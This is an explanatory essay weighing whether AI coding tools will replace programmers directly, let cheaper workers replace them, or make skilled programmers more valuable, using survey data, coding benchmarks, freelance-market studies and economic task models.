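# Do large language models threaten programmers' jobs by replacing them or by letting cheaper, less skilled workers produce code?

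## Programming work, AI coding tools and three answers to the question

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, including source code, that can write prose and working programs on request. Programming tools built on these models first reached a wide public in 2021, and most professional programmers now use one every week. Their effect on programmers' jobs is disputed. One view is that the tools will do the programming, so employers will need fewer people. Another is that employers will still need people but can hire cheaper ones, such as beginners, contractors abroad, or office staff who never learned to program. A third is that the tools make good programmers more valuable and that cheaper software attracts more buyers. All three views assume that the tools work, but they differ on how employers will respond.

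### What employers pay programmers to do

Writing code is only part of the job. Somebody first has to find out what users need, work out whether the team can build it within the budget, and design it. Once the code is written, the team tests it, has colleagues review it, releases it, and maintains it for years as the hardware and users' wishes change. O*NET OnLine's *Software Developers*, the US Department of Labor's description of the occupation, scores the importance of each task out of 100. Analysing what users need scores highest among the core tasks, at 77. Developing or directing tests, programming and documentation scores 73, while modifying existing software and conferring with colleagues about design each score 69.

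Large companies add more steps. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, describe what happens after an engineer writes a change: peers review it, automated tests check that it works with the existing systems, a scan looks for security holes, and someone approves the release. The company must also control who may alter live systems and log every alteration. A tool that writes a function in seconds shortens one step in this process, and how much labour that saves depends on how long the other steps take.

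People call nearly everyone who does this work a "programmer", but the US government counts two main occupations. "Computer programmers", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, turn designs by software developers and engineers into instructions a computer can follow. "Software developers" design the software and often write much of the code too. The split comes from an older way of organising the work, in which engineers and systems analysts specified a program and a programmer coded it. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* also describes programmers as working from specifications that other people draw up.

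The boundary between computer programmers and software developers is blurry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that their duties overlap in some businesses, and O*NET files "Java Developer" under programmers but "Application Developer" under developers. Still, the two groups differ enough to be worth separating. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts median pay in May 2024 at $98,670 for computer programmers and $133,080 for software developers. The Bureau expects companies to automate repetitive programming tasks, and expects some of the more skilled ones to move to developers. A fall in the number of computer programmers, a small occupation of about 121,200 people in 2024, is poor evidence that programming as a whole is shrinking, because some of the work may have moved to people with a different title.

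### From assistants to agents

A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes the program. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) dates the first mainstream assistants to 2021. In the years that Raymond and Dillon studied, the best known, GitHub Copilot, mainly completed the line or function a programmer had begun to type and answered questions in a chat window about what existing code did or why it failed. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched a version for large organisations in January 2023. By mid-2025, 62% of the 5,414 firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample, all of them already GitHub customers, had bought it. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of respondents using AI tools of any kind rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (*A look back before we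 look forward*, 2026).

A coding agent carries out a multi-step programming task on its own after an instruction. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, distinguishes agents from chatbots by delegation. Instead of asking a question and getting an answer, the user hands over a task, and the software inspects files, runs commands, operates other programs and creates or changes whatever the task requires. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. Two competitors gained versions for large organisations later that year, Anthropic's Claude Code in August and Cursor in October. Employment data that stop in mid-2025 are therefore almost entirely about assistants rather than agents.

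Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). These percentages are rough, because an AI model classified the decisions from transcripts and Anthropic sells Claude Code. The division of work is close to the old one between the developer who specifies a program and the programmer who codes it, with the agent in the programmer's place.

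The best current figure for professional developers comes from *AI Coding Agents* (2026) by JetBrains, a programming tools company that surveyed more than 15,000 of them worldwide. In May to July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Use of Claude Code alone rose from 18% of developers in January to 39%. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower use. In April 2026, 59% of its respondents used agents at all and 37% used them daily, up from 14% daily in 2025. The respondents included students and academic researchers, who use agents less, but that can't explain much of the gap, since only 40% of the developers reported daily use. The JetBrains survey's later date may explain part of it, because use was climbing fast that year. JetBrains also set quotas by region and reweighted its answers, whereas Stack Overflow counted whoever chose to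 reply, a weakness that Our World in Data stresses. Although JetBrains sells AI coding tools, I would still lean on its figure for professionals because it sampled more carefully.

Surveys now tend to count assistants and agents together because the products have merged. Copilot, the original assistant, has agent functions too. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use either kind of tool do so daily. They use AI mostly to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. Similarly, in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it, but only 7% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Use is shifting towards operating software, however.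 In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent on this rose from 14% to 21% in seven months, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

There is less data on use outside software. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than five million weekly users in June 2026. About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, were knowledge workers outside software development, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Among people with individual accounts, the number of non-developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, though the size of that increase mostly reflects how few there were at the start. These figures cover one product's users, not all office workers, so they can't be compared with the 90%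 for developers.

Not all of these people are programming. OpenAI's knowledge workers mainly make documents such as reports and spreadsheets. But some people produce software, and Anthropic gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. This is called non-expert code generation, in which people without programming training produce working code by instructing an AI tool. Managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups outside software in Anthropic's sample.

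### Three accounts of one team

Imagine a company with ten developers, each on $150,000 a year, who between them produce a steady amount of software. The company buys AI tools. (The salaries are invented, and the sums leave out the price of the tools.)

Under *direct substitution*, an AI tool does work that a company used to pay a developer to do, so the same output needs fewer people. If a team of ten developers is cut to six, each has to produce two-thirds more than before to match the old team's output, and the payroll falls from $1.5 million to $900,000.

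Under *cheaper-labour substitution*, the company replaces its skilled developers with lower-paid workers who use the tools. These might be recent graduates, a contractor's staff in a country with lower wages, or analysts from the finance department. If the company hires ten of them at $80,000 each, the payroll falls to $800,000. There are still ten jobs, but different people hold them.

*Complementarity* means that more of one input makes another more productive, and here the inputs are AI tools and skilled programmers. If each of the ten developers produces two-thirds more, the team produces as much as nearly seventeen people would have without the tools. The company keeps paying all ten because its customers want the extra software.

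Direct substitution and complementarity can start from the same productivity gain, and which one follows depends on whether more software is worth paying for. Cheaper-labour substitution depends instead on whether the tool supplies the skill that newcomers lack. If a tool doubles everybody's speed but beginners still can't spot a bad design, a company has little reason to replace its experienced programmers with them.

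The example also shows why a count of jobs can't decide the question. The company saves a similar amount either way, $600,000 by direct substitution and $700,000 by cheaper-labour substitution, but headcount falls by four in the first case and not at all in the second. To detect cheaper-labour substitution, you need to know who holds the jobs, where they work and what they earn. A real company may also do some of everything, and employment figures capture only the net result. Raymond and Dillon separate three channels, which correspond fairly well to the three accounts: higher productivity on existing tasks, a reallocation of tasks across roles and levels of seniority, and a larger scale of software production.

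The three accounts differ in who loses. Direct substitution hurts programmers as a group, including the six who stay, because four former colleagues now compete for their jobs. Cheaper-labour substitution hurts people whose pay depends on a scarce skill and helps those who will do the work for less, so a new graduate might welcome it. Complementarity hurts few programmers.

The sensible response also depends on which answer is right. A government that expected direct substitution would fund income support and retrain programmers for other occupations, which would make little sense under complementarity, where the shortage is of people who can use the tools well. Cheaper-labour substitution raises the question of whether a qualified person should have to sign off software that handles money or medical records. It also makes long training a riskier investment for students.

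The models' capabilities do not settle which account is right. In *Will AI replace coders*, Vredenburgh and Wong (2026) object to inferring what will happen to work from what a model can do. They give the example of virtual reality, which technology leaders promoted for years as the next platform for office work but which has struggled to spread beyond a few industries and uses. The comparison fits other occupations better than programming, where adoption is already near-universal. But their objection still applies where adoption is high, because even with nine developers in ten using agents every week, the team of ten could still go any of the three ways. Their interviews also found a loss that payroll data would not show. Coders who had kept their jobs and much of their control over them worried about becoming "babysitters" for AI and being held responsible for work they had not written.

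### Other reasons for the fall in hiring

Programmer hiring began to fall before most employers had bought AI coding tools, which complicates every before-and-after comparison. Technology companies had hired unusually fast during the pandemic. In Raymond and Dillon's data, monthly hires of technical staff rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of existing technical employees during 2021, and some correction was likely even without AI.

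Then interest rates rose. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and future profits worth less today, which hurts companies that spend on engineers now in the hope of revenue later. The technical hiring rate began to fall in March 2022, as the Federal Reserve started to raise rates quickly, eight months before the release of ChatGPT and ten months before Copilot launched for large organisations. Hiring also slowed at firms that never bought Copilot, where the average monthly hiring rate across all staff fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the wider economic contraction accounts for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022, so AI could explain at most half of it.

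US tax law also made programmers more expensive to employ. Until the end of 2021, a company could deduct the full cost of developing software, most of it salaries, in the year it spent the money. From 2022, a provision of the 2017 tax act made companies spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the law treated that year as half a year. It therefore owed 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, even though it had made no profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025 but kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign work. It is hard to say how many jobs were lost because of the rule, because it most affected firms that employ many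 programmers, and those firms also have the most use for AI coding tools.

The firms that went on to buy Copilot had hired faster than others in the 2021 boom and cut back harder in the 2022 slump. Raymond and Dillon show that this distorts a simple comparison of buyers with non-buyers before and after ChatGPT's release. In that comparison, hiring at the buyers appears to fall by 10.1%, which would suggest that AI destroys jobs, but their technical headcount appears to rise by 6.7%, which would suggest that it creates them. Both numbers largely reflect the boom, which made later hiring look low by comparison and left these firms with more staff.

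## The case that AI replaces programmers directly

Matt Shumer (2026), the head of a small AI company, wrote in his February essay *Something big is happening in AI*: "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." He says he describes an app to an AI agent in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product. The agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through its buttons and reworks whatever falls short. Shumer finds the result "usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he was still steering the agent and editing its output.

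Shumer extends his argument beyond his own case. Earlier machines each replaced one kind of skill, so a displaced factory worker could retrain for office work. He calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work", which improves at the new occupation while the worker is still training for it. If so, a programmer who moved from coding into design or management would only delay being replaced. Shumer thinks technology workers are the first to go through this, and he cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

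Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The newsletter also reports that two OpenAI leaders made strong claims: Greg Brockman said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted.

Nearly all of these people build or sell AI, and Amodei's forecast is about office work in general. Shumer's essay is a personal account. Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objects that Shumer offers no data to show that agents can write whole complex apps without errors. But better evidence than the essay is now available on what agents can do and on what some firms have stopped paying for.

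### From tasks to jobs

Whether a tool that can program will reduce the number of programmers is partly an economic question. The usual starting point is the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or capital, meaning machines and software. The tasks are arranged along a line one unit long, with those that favour people most at the far end, N. Machines do everything up to a point called I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of the value produced is N − I. If machines do the first fifth of the tasks, workers receive four-fifths of the value.

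A firm's wage bill is the value of its output multiplied by labour's share of that value. Automating more tasks changes both. Labour's share falls because fewer tasks are left for people (the *displacement effect*). The value of output rises because production is cheaper, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks (the *productivity effect*). The productivity effect does not necessarily outweigh the displacement effect.

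Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the automation most likely to reduce demand for labour is the mediocre kind, which they call "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which displaced staff without saving much, so there was little productivity effect to make up for the loss. Programmers are expensive and AI tools are cheap, so a coding agent that works well should produce a large productivity effect.

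Even if AI raises total demand for labour, the extra demand can go to people other than programmers. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of the value produced on American farms fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour across the whole economy still rose, because production and jobs shifted to industry. Someone can therefore accept the optimistic view of overall demand for labour and still expect AI to displace programmers.

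The third part of the model is the creation of new tasks, which moves N outwards and brings people back into production (the *reinstatement effect*). Programming came about this way. Acemoglu and Restrepo list app development, database design and computer security among the tasks that computers created while taking over clerical work. But new tasks don't always keep pace with displacement. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered US labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, while from 1987 to 2017, well before coding agents existed, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%.

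Take the team of ten developers again. If AI removes 40% of the labour in each unit of software, six people can produce the old output, and the company needs 67% more output (10/6 of the old level) to keep all ten. If output grows by 30%, the team shrinks to about eight. The required growth climbs steeply as the tools improve:

| Labour removed per unit of software | Team needed for the old output | Growth in output that keeps ten jobs |
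|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 25% |
| 40% | 6 | 67% |
| 60% | 4 | 150% |
| 80% | 2 | 400% |

New tasks reduce the growth needed to save every job. If supervising agents and checking their code adds back a tenth of the original labour, the team needs seven people for the old output, and growth of 43% is enough. But the steep rise in the last column is the best argument for direct substitution. Demand for software may well grow by a quarter in a few years. If a tool goes from removing 40% of the labour to removing 80%, though, saving every job requires a fivefold increase, which is much harder to count on.

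### What agents can finish

How much labour the tools can remove depends on how often they produce usable work. Two recent tests come closer to measuring this than older coding benchmarks, which mostly checked whether a small fix passed automated tests.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on entire freelance projects, giving them the client's brief and files. According to 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, it contains 240 real projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Judging by AI proved unreliable and overstated one OpenAI model's score almost threefold.

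In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, helped by a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model the company released in November 2026, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. That is a very fast rise in thirteen months, but it is weaker evidence about programming than about remote work in general, because the 23 fields include architecture, animation, audio and 3D modelling as well as web applications and data analysis.

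FrontierCode tests only programming. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, worked with more than 20 developers who maintain well-known open-source projects, and each developer spent over 40 hours on every task they built. The grading assesses whether the maintainer would accept the change into the project. Lu, Pan and colleagues explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) that some criteria are blockers, such as working correctly or leaving unrelated files alone. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all earns a weighted score that also reflects style and readability.

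One of their examples shows how demanding this is. The task was to route every warning message in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaved correctly, but the change failed the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changed where warnings go, those remaining lines would still go to the old place.

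Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on it, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The score is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. But because no solution can earn more than 100% and every blocked one earns zero, at least 49.1% of solutions must have cleared all the blockers.

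An agent that succeeds half the time saves less than half the labour, because someone has to check which attempts succeeded. In an invented example, a developer needs ten hours to write a change and two hours to check the agent's version. If half the attempts fail and the developer then writes those changes from scratch, each change takes an average of seven hours (two plus half of ten), which saves 30%. A 60% success rate saves 40%. If checking takes five hours, a 50% success rate saves nothing. The current scores are compatible with the 40% example, but also with much smaller savings in companies where review is slow.

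### Where clients have stopped paying people

Freelance work is the natural place to look for early signs of AI replacing programmers, because a company that no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone.

Ryan Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses spending records from thousands of businesses that pay bills and run company cards through Ramp, where he works. It follows firms that were buying labour on Upwork, Fiverr and similar marketplaces in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, through to the third quarter of 2025. Over roughly the same period, the marketplaces' share of all spending in the data fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

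Those totals could have many causes, so Stevens compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers at the start. If AI was replacing freelancers, the heaviest users should have cut them most and bought the most AI, and they did. Relative to the lightest users, the freelance marketplaces' share of their spending fell by 15 percentage points and the AI companies' share rose by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that for each dollar these firms cut from freelance labour, they spent three cents more on AI. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, which makes little difference to the argument.) His estimate for the next-heaviest users is 30 cents, and he thinks the true figure is between the two.

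Three cents on the dollar may be an enormous saving, but the data would look roughly the same if firms had dropped their freelancers for unrelated reasons while buying a little AI, as nearly everybody was. The selection of firms adds to this worry, because a business that spends heavily on freelancers in one particular quarter is often in the middle of a project, and its spending falls when the project ends, with or without ChatGPT. Stevens notes that the heaviest users' freelance spending was already unusually high at the end of 2021, though he points out that the later drop was larger and lasted.

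The records also leave out AI bought from Microsoft and Google, including GitHub Copilot, and the pay of any engineers firms hired to run their AI systems in-house. They don't separate programmers from copywriters or designers either. The study is decent evidence that some firms replaced some contract work with AI, but it doesn't show how much of that work was code. Stevens also says explicitly that total demand for labour could still have risen.

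Studies of job postings give more direct evidence about programming. Stevens cites Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), who found large declines in freelance postings for coding, as well as for writing and image creation. Other research he reviews found steady or rising demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development. Demand for freelance programming seems to have fallen for routine work but held up for work on AI itself.

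The study covering the longest period is by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), it found that demand in the job categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% across 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Those categories include more than programming, and the drop is modest for a market where cancelling work is so easy. The study also found that education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. Direct replacement doesn't explain these changes in hiring, which seem to fit the cheaper-labour account better.

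More recent counts show steeper falls. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, draws on a tally of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects. Postings in IT and networking, a field close to programming, fell by 27% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects across Upwork fell by 29.3%, against 19.1% for all projects. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting its business in contracts of $500 or less, the price range of a small website change. A client can now ask a chatbot to make that change, and then no freelancer gets the work, not even a cheap one. But these counts have no comparison group, so a weak economy or a rival marketplace could explain part of the fall.

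OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets for AI-related freelance projects. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same line of work, and hourly contracts ran to about 41% more hours, but the hourly rates on offer were only 1.5% higher. This looks like the reinstatement effect on a small scale, with new tasks bringing freelancers more hours but not much better hourly pay.

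### Finishing a task and doing a job

Critics of the replacement view mostly accept that agents can do difficult things quickly. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) grant this in their reply to Shumer but reject nearly everything he concludes from it. They dispute the inference that AI will eliminate an occupation if it can complete the tasks involved. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) likewise argues that AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating it, because institutions want an accountable human, the work needs judgement, or lower costs bring in more customers.

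Shumer no longer writes code, but he still decides which app to build, describes it and tests the result, and he still has his job. The O*NET ratings in the previous section put analysing users' needs above programming in importance, and someone has already done much of that analysis by the time an agent receives a description of the app.

Models also score lower on ordinary office work than coding benchmarks might suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models regular work from their own research organisation, such as planning projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards they apply to staff. The best models averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the standard for an employee. Cognition, which has a commercial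 interest in saying otherwise, writes that agentic software engineering "remains far from solved" because models misjudge what the user wants and miss constraints that nobody wrote down.

Defenders can fairly reply that agents keep taking on longer and vaguer work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. It says Fable 5.2 can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days and coordinate over a thousand subordinate agents. These are a vendor's claims, and a migration is about as well specified as a large job gets. FrontierCode 2.0 is better evidence because it deliberately leaves requirements unstated, so the agent must infer them from the project. Scores rose from 32.4% to 49.1% between two successive models,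 so this kind of judgement is improving too. In the task model, the boundary I is still moving, and it has reached tasks that critics had thought were safe from automation.

An AI agent can replace programmers without doing anyone's whole job. In the team of ten, each developer loses 40% of their tasks, so the company can give the remaining work to six people and no longer needs the other four. The critics are right that the occupation survives, but those four could still lose their jobs. More demand for software could protect them, as could a remaining human step that limits the pace of all the other work.

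### What should happen if this account is right

If AI replaces programmers directly, headcount should fall first where a company needs a fixed amount of software work, such as maintaining an internal payroll system. It should fall later, or not at all, where the company can sell more software. It should also fall more at companies that use AI agents heavily than at similar companies that don't. A layoff announcement that mentions AI is weak evidence of replacement, since firms cut staff for many reasons.

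Pay is harder to predict, because the task model predicts the total wage bill but not how it is split between jobs and salaries. A wage bill of $900,000 could pay six developers $150,000 each or ten developers $90,000 each. Most of the adjustment should come through lost jobs if displaced programmers can easily find other work, but salaries should fall as well if they can't.

Beginners are likely to lose jobs first because they tend to get small, clearly described tasks, which agents already handle well, while senior developers spend more of their time on design and on deciding what to build. But in Shumer's version of the argument, seniority doesn't protect developers permanently. As agents get better at handling vague instructions, job losses should spread to more senior developers. If experienced developers stayed in demand year after year, that would be evidence against his argument.

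Companies in high-wage countries have the strongest incentive to automate because they save the most by replacing their programmers. Contractors in low-wage countries should lose work too, since a company that can specify a job clearly enough to send it abroad can also specify it for an AI agent. If programming jobs instead grow in those countries while they shrink in the United States, employers are still paying people to do the work, so the shift is not direct substitution by AI.

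## The case that cheaper workers with AI tools replace skilled programmers

An employer can spend less on programmers if an AI tool lets someone on a lower salary produce acceptable software, even if the tool can't do the whole job itself. Much software only has to meet a modest standard. A form for booking a company's meeting rooms can be slow and have badly organised code, and as long as it rarely fails, few companies would pay an expert to improve it. A skilled programmer would write a better form, but the employer weighs the difference in quality against the difference in salary.

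The developer Tom MacWright, quoted on Simon Willison's programming blog (2024), worried less about programmers losing their skills than about the job, which he thought might "drift from the perception and dynamics of a skilled trade" to those of an unskilled one, with lower pay. Companies now hire engineers who try to keep a model of the whole program in their heads. MacWright imagined companies instead hiring many people to write prompts, generating perhaps five versions of an application, and testing all five on users. A change that lets less trained, lower-paid people do a job is usually called *deskilling*.

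In *What do coders do after AI?*, Dash (2026), a technology executive and writer, divides coders into a large group who took up programming as a stable, well-paid career and a smaller group who would do it anyway on nights and weekends. He expects employers to be ruthless with the first group, because its members mostly write standard business code, which AI systems can now produce in bulk. Dash says lower-paid product staff, who decide what software should do, could have an AI system write the code, or managers could instruct the system themselves. Only the first option replaces coders with cheaper workers, and he doesn't say which he expects to be more common.

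In an earlier post, *Vibe Coding* (2025), Dash claimed that investors put billions into these tools because they wanted to weaken coders and cut their pay. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, because an employer with no such intention would still hire the cheaper worker if doing so saved money overall.

The computer scientist Cal Newport reached a similar conclusion after Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described running five coding agents at once and switching between them to check their work. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport expects a profession organised this way to have fewer and worse-paid jobs, because managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code from scratch. He offers little support for that premise, and several of his readers dispute it. One says that specifying an application so that it stays maintainable is hard, and that engineers who can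 run dozens of agents well will be in great demand. Another asks whether people who write Python are deskilled because they no longer write assembly language, the close-to-machine code that early programmers used. Cherny's example can't settle the matter because he is an expert. To support Newport's premise, a beginner would have to get similar results from the same five agents.

### From pin factories to programming departments

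The theory behind this account dates from 1832, when Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, published *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*. Adam Smith had already explained that dividing up work makes it faster, because people improve with practice, lose no time switching between jobs and invent machines for the steps they repeat. Babbage added that it also saves money on wages. If one person makes the whole product, the employer has to pay for the skill that the hardest step requires, even while that person is doing easy work. If the work is split up, the employer can pay for only as much skill as each step needs.

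His main example is an English pin factory where ten people, including two children, worked on the pins. Their pay ranged from 4½ pence a day for a boy who helped make the heads to 6 shillings (72 pence) for the man who whitened the finished pins. The labour in a pound of pins cost about 13 pence. It would have cost about 46 pence if the best-paid man had done every step himself at the same speed. The whole saving comes from lower pay, since the work takes the same time either way.

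Babbage thought the same held for mental work, where it spares an employer from using "an accomplished mathematician in performing the lowest processes of arithmetic". His example was a huge set of mathematical tables that the French government had produced. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than the better educated. Babbage expected his calculating engine to replace everyone in that group. In this example, breaking skilled work into simple steps made it first cheap and then possible to automate.

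In 1974, Harry Braverman developed Babbage's principle into a general theory of modern work. According to The Next Layer's review of his *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman argued that managers separate planning from execution and give the planning to a few people, which makes everyone else cheaper to employ and easier to control. He saw the same pattern in computing, where companies had arranged the work into a hierarchy of systems analysts, programmers, machine operators and typists who punched data onto cards, with a level of pay for each. "Programmer" could mean someone who designed a system or someone who mechanically translated another person's instructions into code, and Braverman thought employers had reduced most programmers to translators.

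The sociologist Philip Kraft applied the theory to programming. In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), he argued that managers had deliberately changed programming so that they could replace skilled workers with less skilled, less expensive ones. He thought their main tool was structured programming, which builds programs from a few standard patterns instead of letting the computer jump freely between parts of the code. Kraft also wrote that managers routinely replaced experienced programmers with younger, cheaper ones. According to him, management consultants hoped to replace most application programmers with a few advanced computer scientists and a larger number of "nonprogrammers, such as managers or clerks". Dash's product staff, who work with a coding agent, are similar to those nonprogrammers.

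Edsger Dijkstra's *A book review* (1978) rejected nearly all of this. He had championed structured programming, so he wasn't a neutral reader, but his objections are still useful. He complained that Kraft gave almost no evidence, and he could not believe that any manager would throw away experienced people when competence was so scarce. He argued instead that machines had taken over the clerical part of programming and left the difficult part, while society kept asking for more ambitious software. In his view, the profession therefore needed more intellectual skill than before, and the people in trouble were older programmers with little formal training.

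The later history of the occupation mostly supports Dijkstra. In the US, software developers, who both design and write programs, far outnumber computer programmers, the occupation closest to coding from other people's specifications. If employers had kept splitting up the work as Braverman and Kraft described, people who code from specifications would now form the industry's broad, low-paid base. AI agents can now do much of that coding, so the cheaper-labour account is right only if lower-paid people can do the planning and checking that remain.

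### How automation can raise or lower the value of a skill

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson work out when automation opens a job to less skilled people. They start with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. In the United States between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Computers had removed basic bookkeeping from the accounting clerks' job and left the problem-solving. They had removed price calculations and record-keeping from the inventory clerks' job, leaving mostly counting and stocking shelves.

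In the model, every skilled task and every worker has a place on a scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task up to *e* and none above it. Generic tasks that anyone can do, such as greeting customers, fall below zero. An occupation is a bundle of generic tasks and skilled tasks up to some maximum, φ. A worker must do every task in the bundle that machines don't, and produces nothing if they lack the skill for even one of them. Without automation, only people whose *e* is at least φ can enter the occupation.

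Machines take over skilled tasks from the easiest up to a point *I* on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one occupation's hardest task is at 0.4, another's is at 0.7, and *I* moves from 0.3 to 0.5. Workers' skills are spread evenly along the scale, so at the start 60% of them can do the first job and 30% can do the second. After the change, machines do every skilled task in the first job. Anyone can do what remains, so newcomers arrive and pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. In the second job, machines do more of the supporting tasks, but the hardest task still needs a person. The same 30% qualify, they get more done, and their pay rises.

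Automating a job's expert tasks lowers pay and lets more people in, while automating its inexpert tasks raises pay and, if the remaining work becomes more specialised, as it did for accounting clerks, reduces the number of people who qualify. Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They rated the expertise in each task by the words in its official description, on the theory that specialised work is described in rare words specific to one field. When an occupation came to require more expertise, pay tended to rise and employment to fall. The reverse tended to happen when it came to require less. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that gained tasks also gaining jobs.

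The tests cover a long period and many occupations, but nearly all of that period predates language models. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may also have lost jobs because fewer, more productive clerks could meet the demand for bookkeeping. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 1% (a price elasticity of demand above one). Whether demand for software responds that strongly is part of the dispute over programmers' jobs.

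### Whether coding is the expert part of the job

The same task can be expert in one job and inexpert in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of proofreading, a minor chore for a professor but the central skill of an editorial assistant. They think coding is similar. Senior engineers treat routine code, syntax and ordinary debugging as the easy part of their work, so a tool that takes these over leaves them more time for design and should raise their pay. For junior engineers, writing code that works is the expert task and the one employers paid them for, so Autor and Thompson predict lower pay for beginners. They also expect that the field may attract more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

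That describes newcomers undercutting beginners, but MacWright and Dash fear for skilled programmers too. For a newcomer to take a senior engineer's job, the tool would also have to do the senior's expert tasks, including designing the software and judging whether a change is safe. Under the model, if AI does nine of a job's ten expert tasks, the job is still closed to anyone who can't do the tenth. Current agents leave such work undone. The FrontierCode results show that they still make changes a project's maintainer would reject, so somebody has to tell the good changes from the bad.

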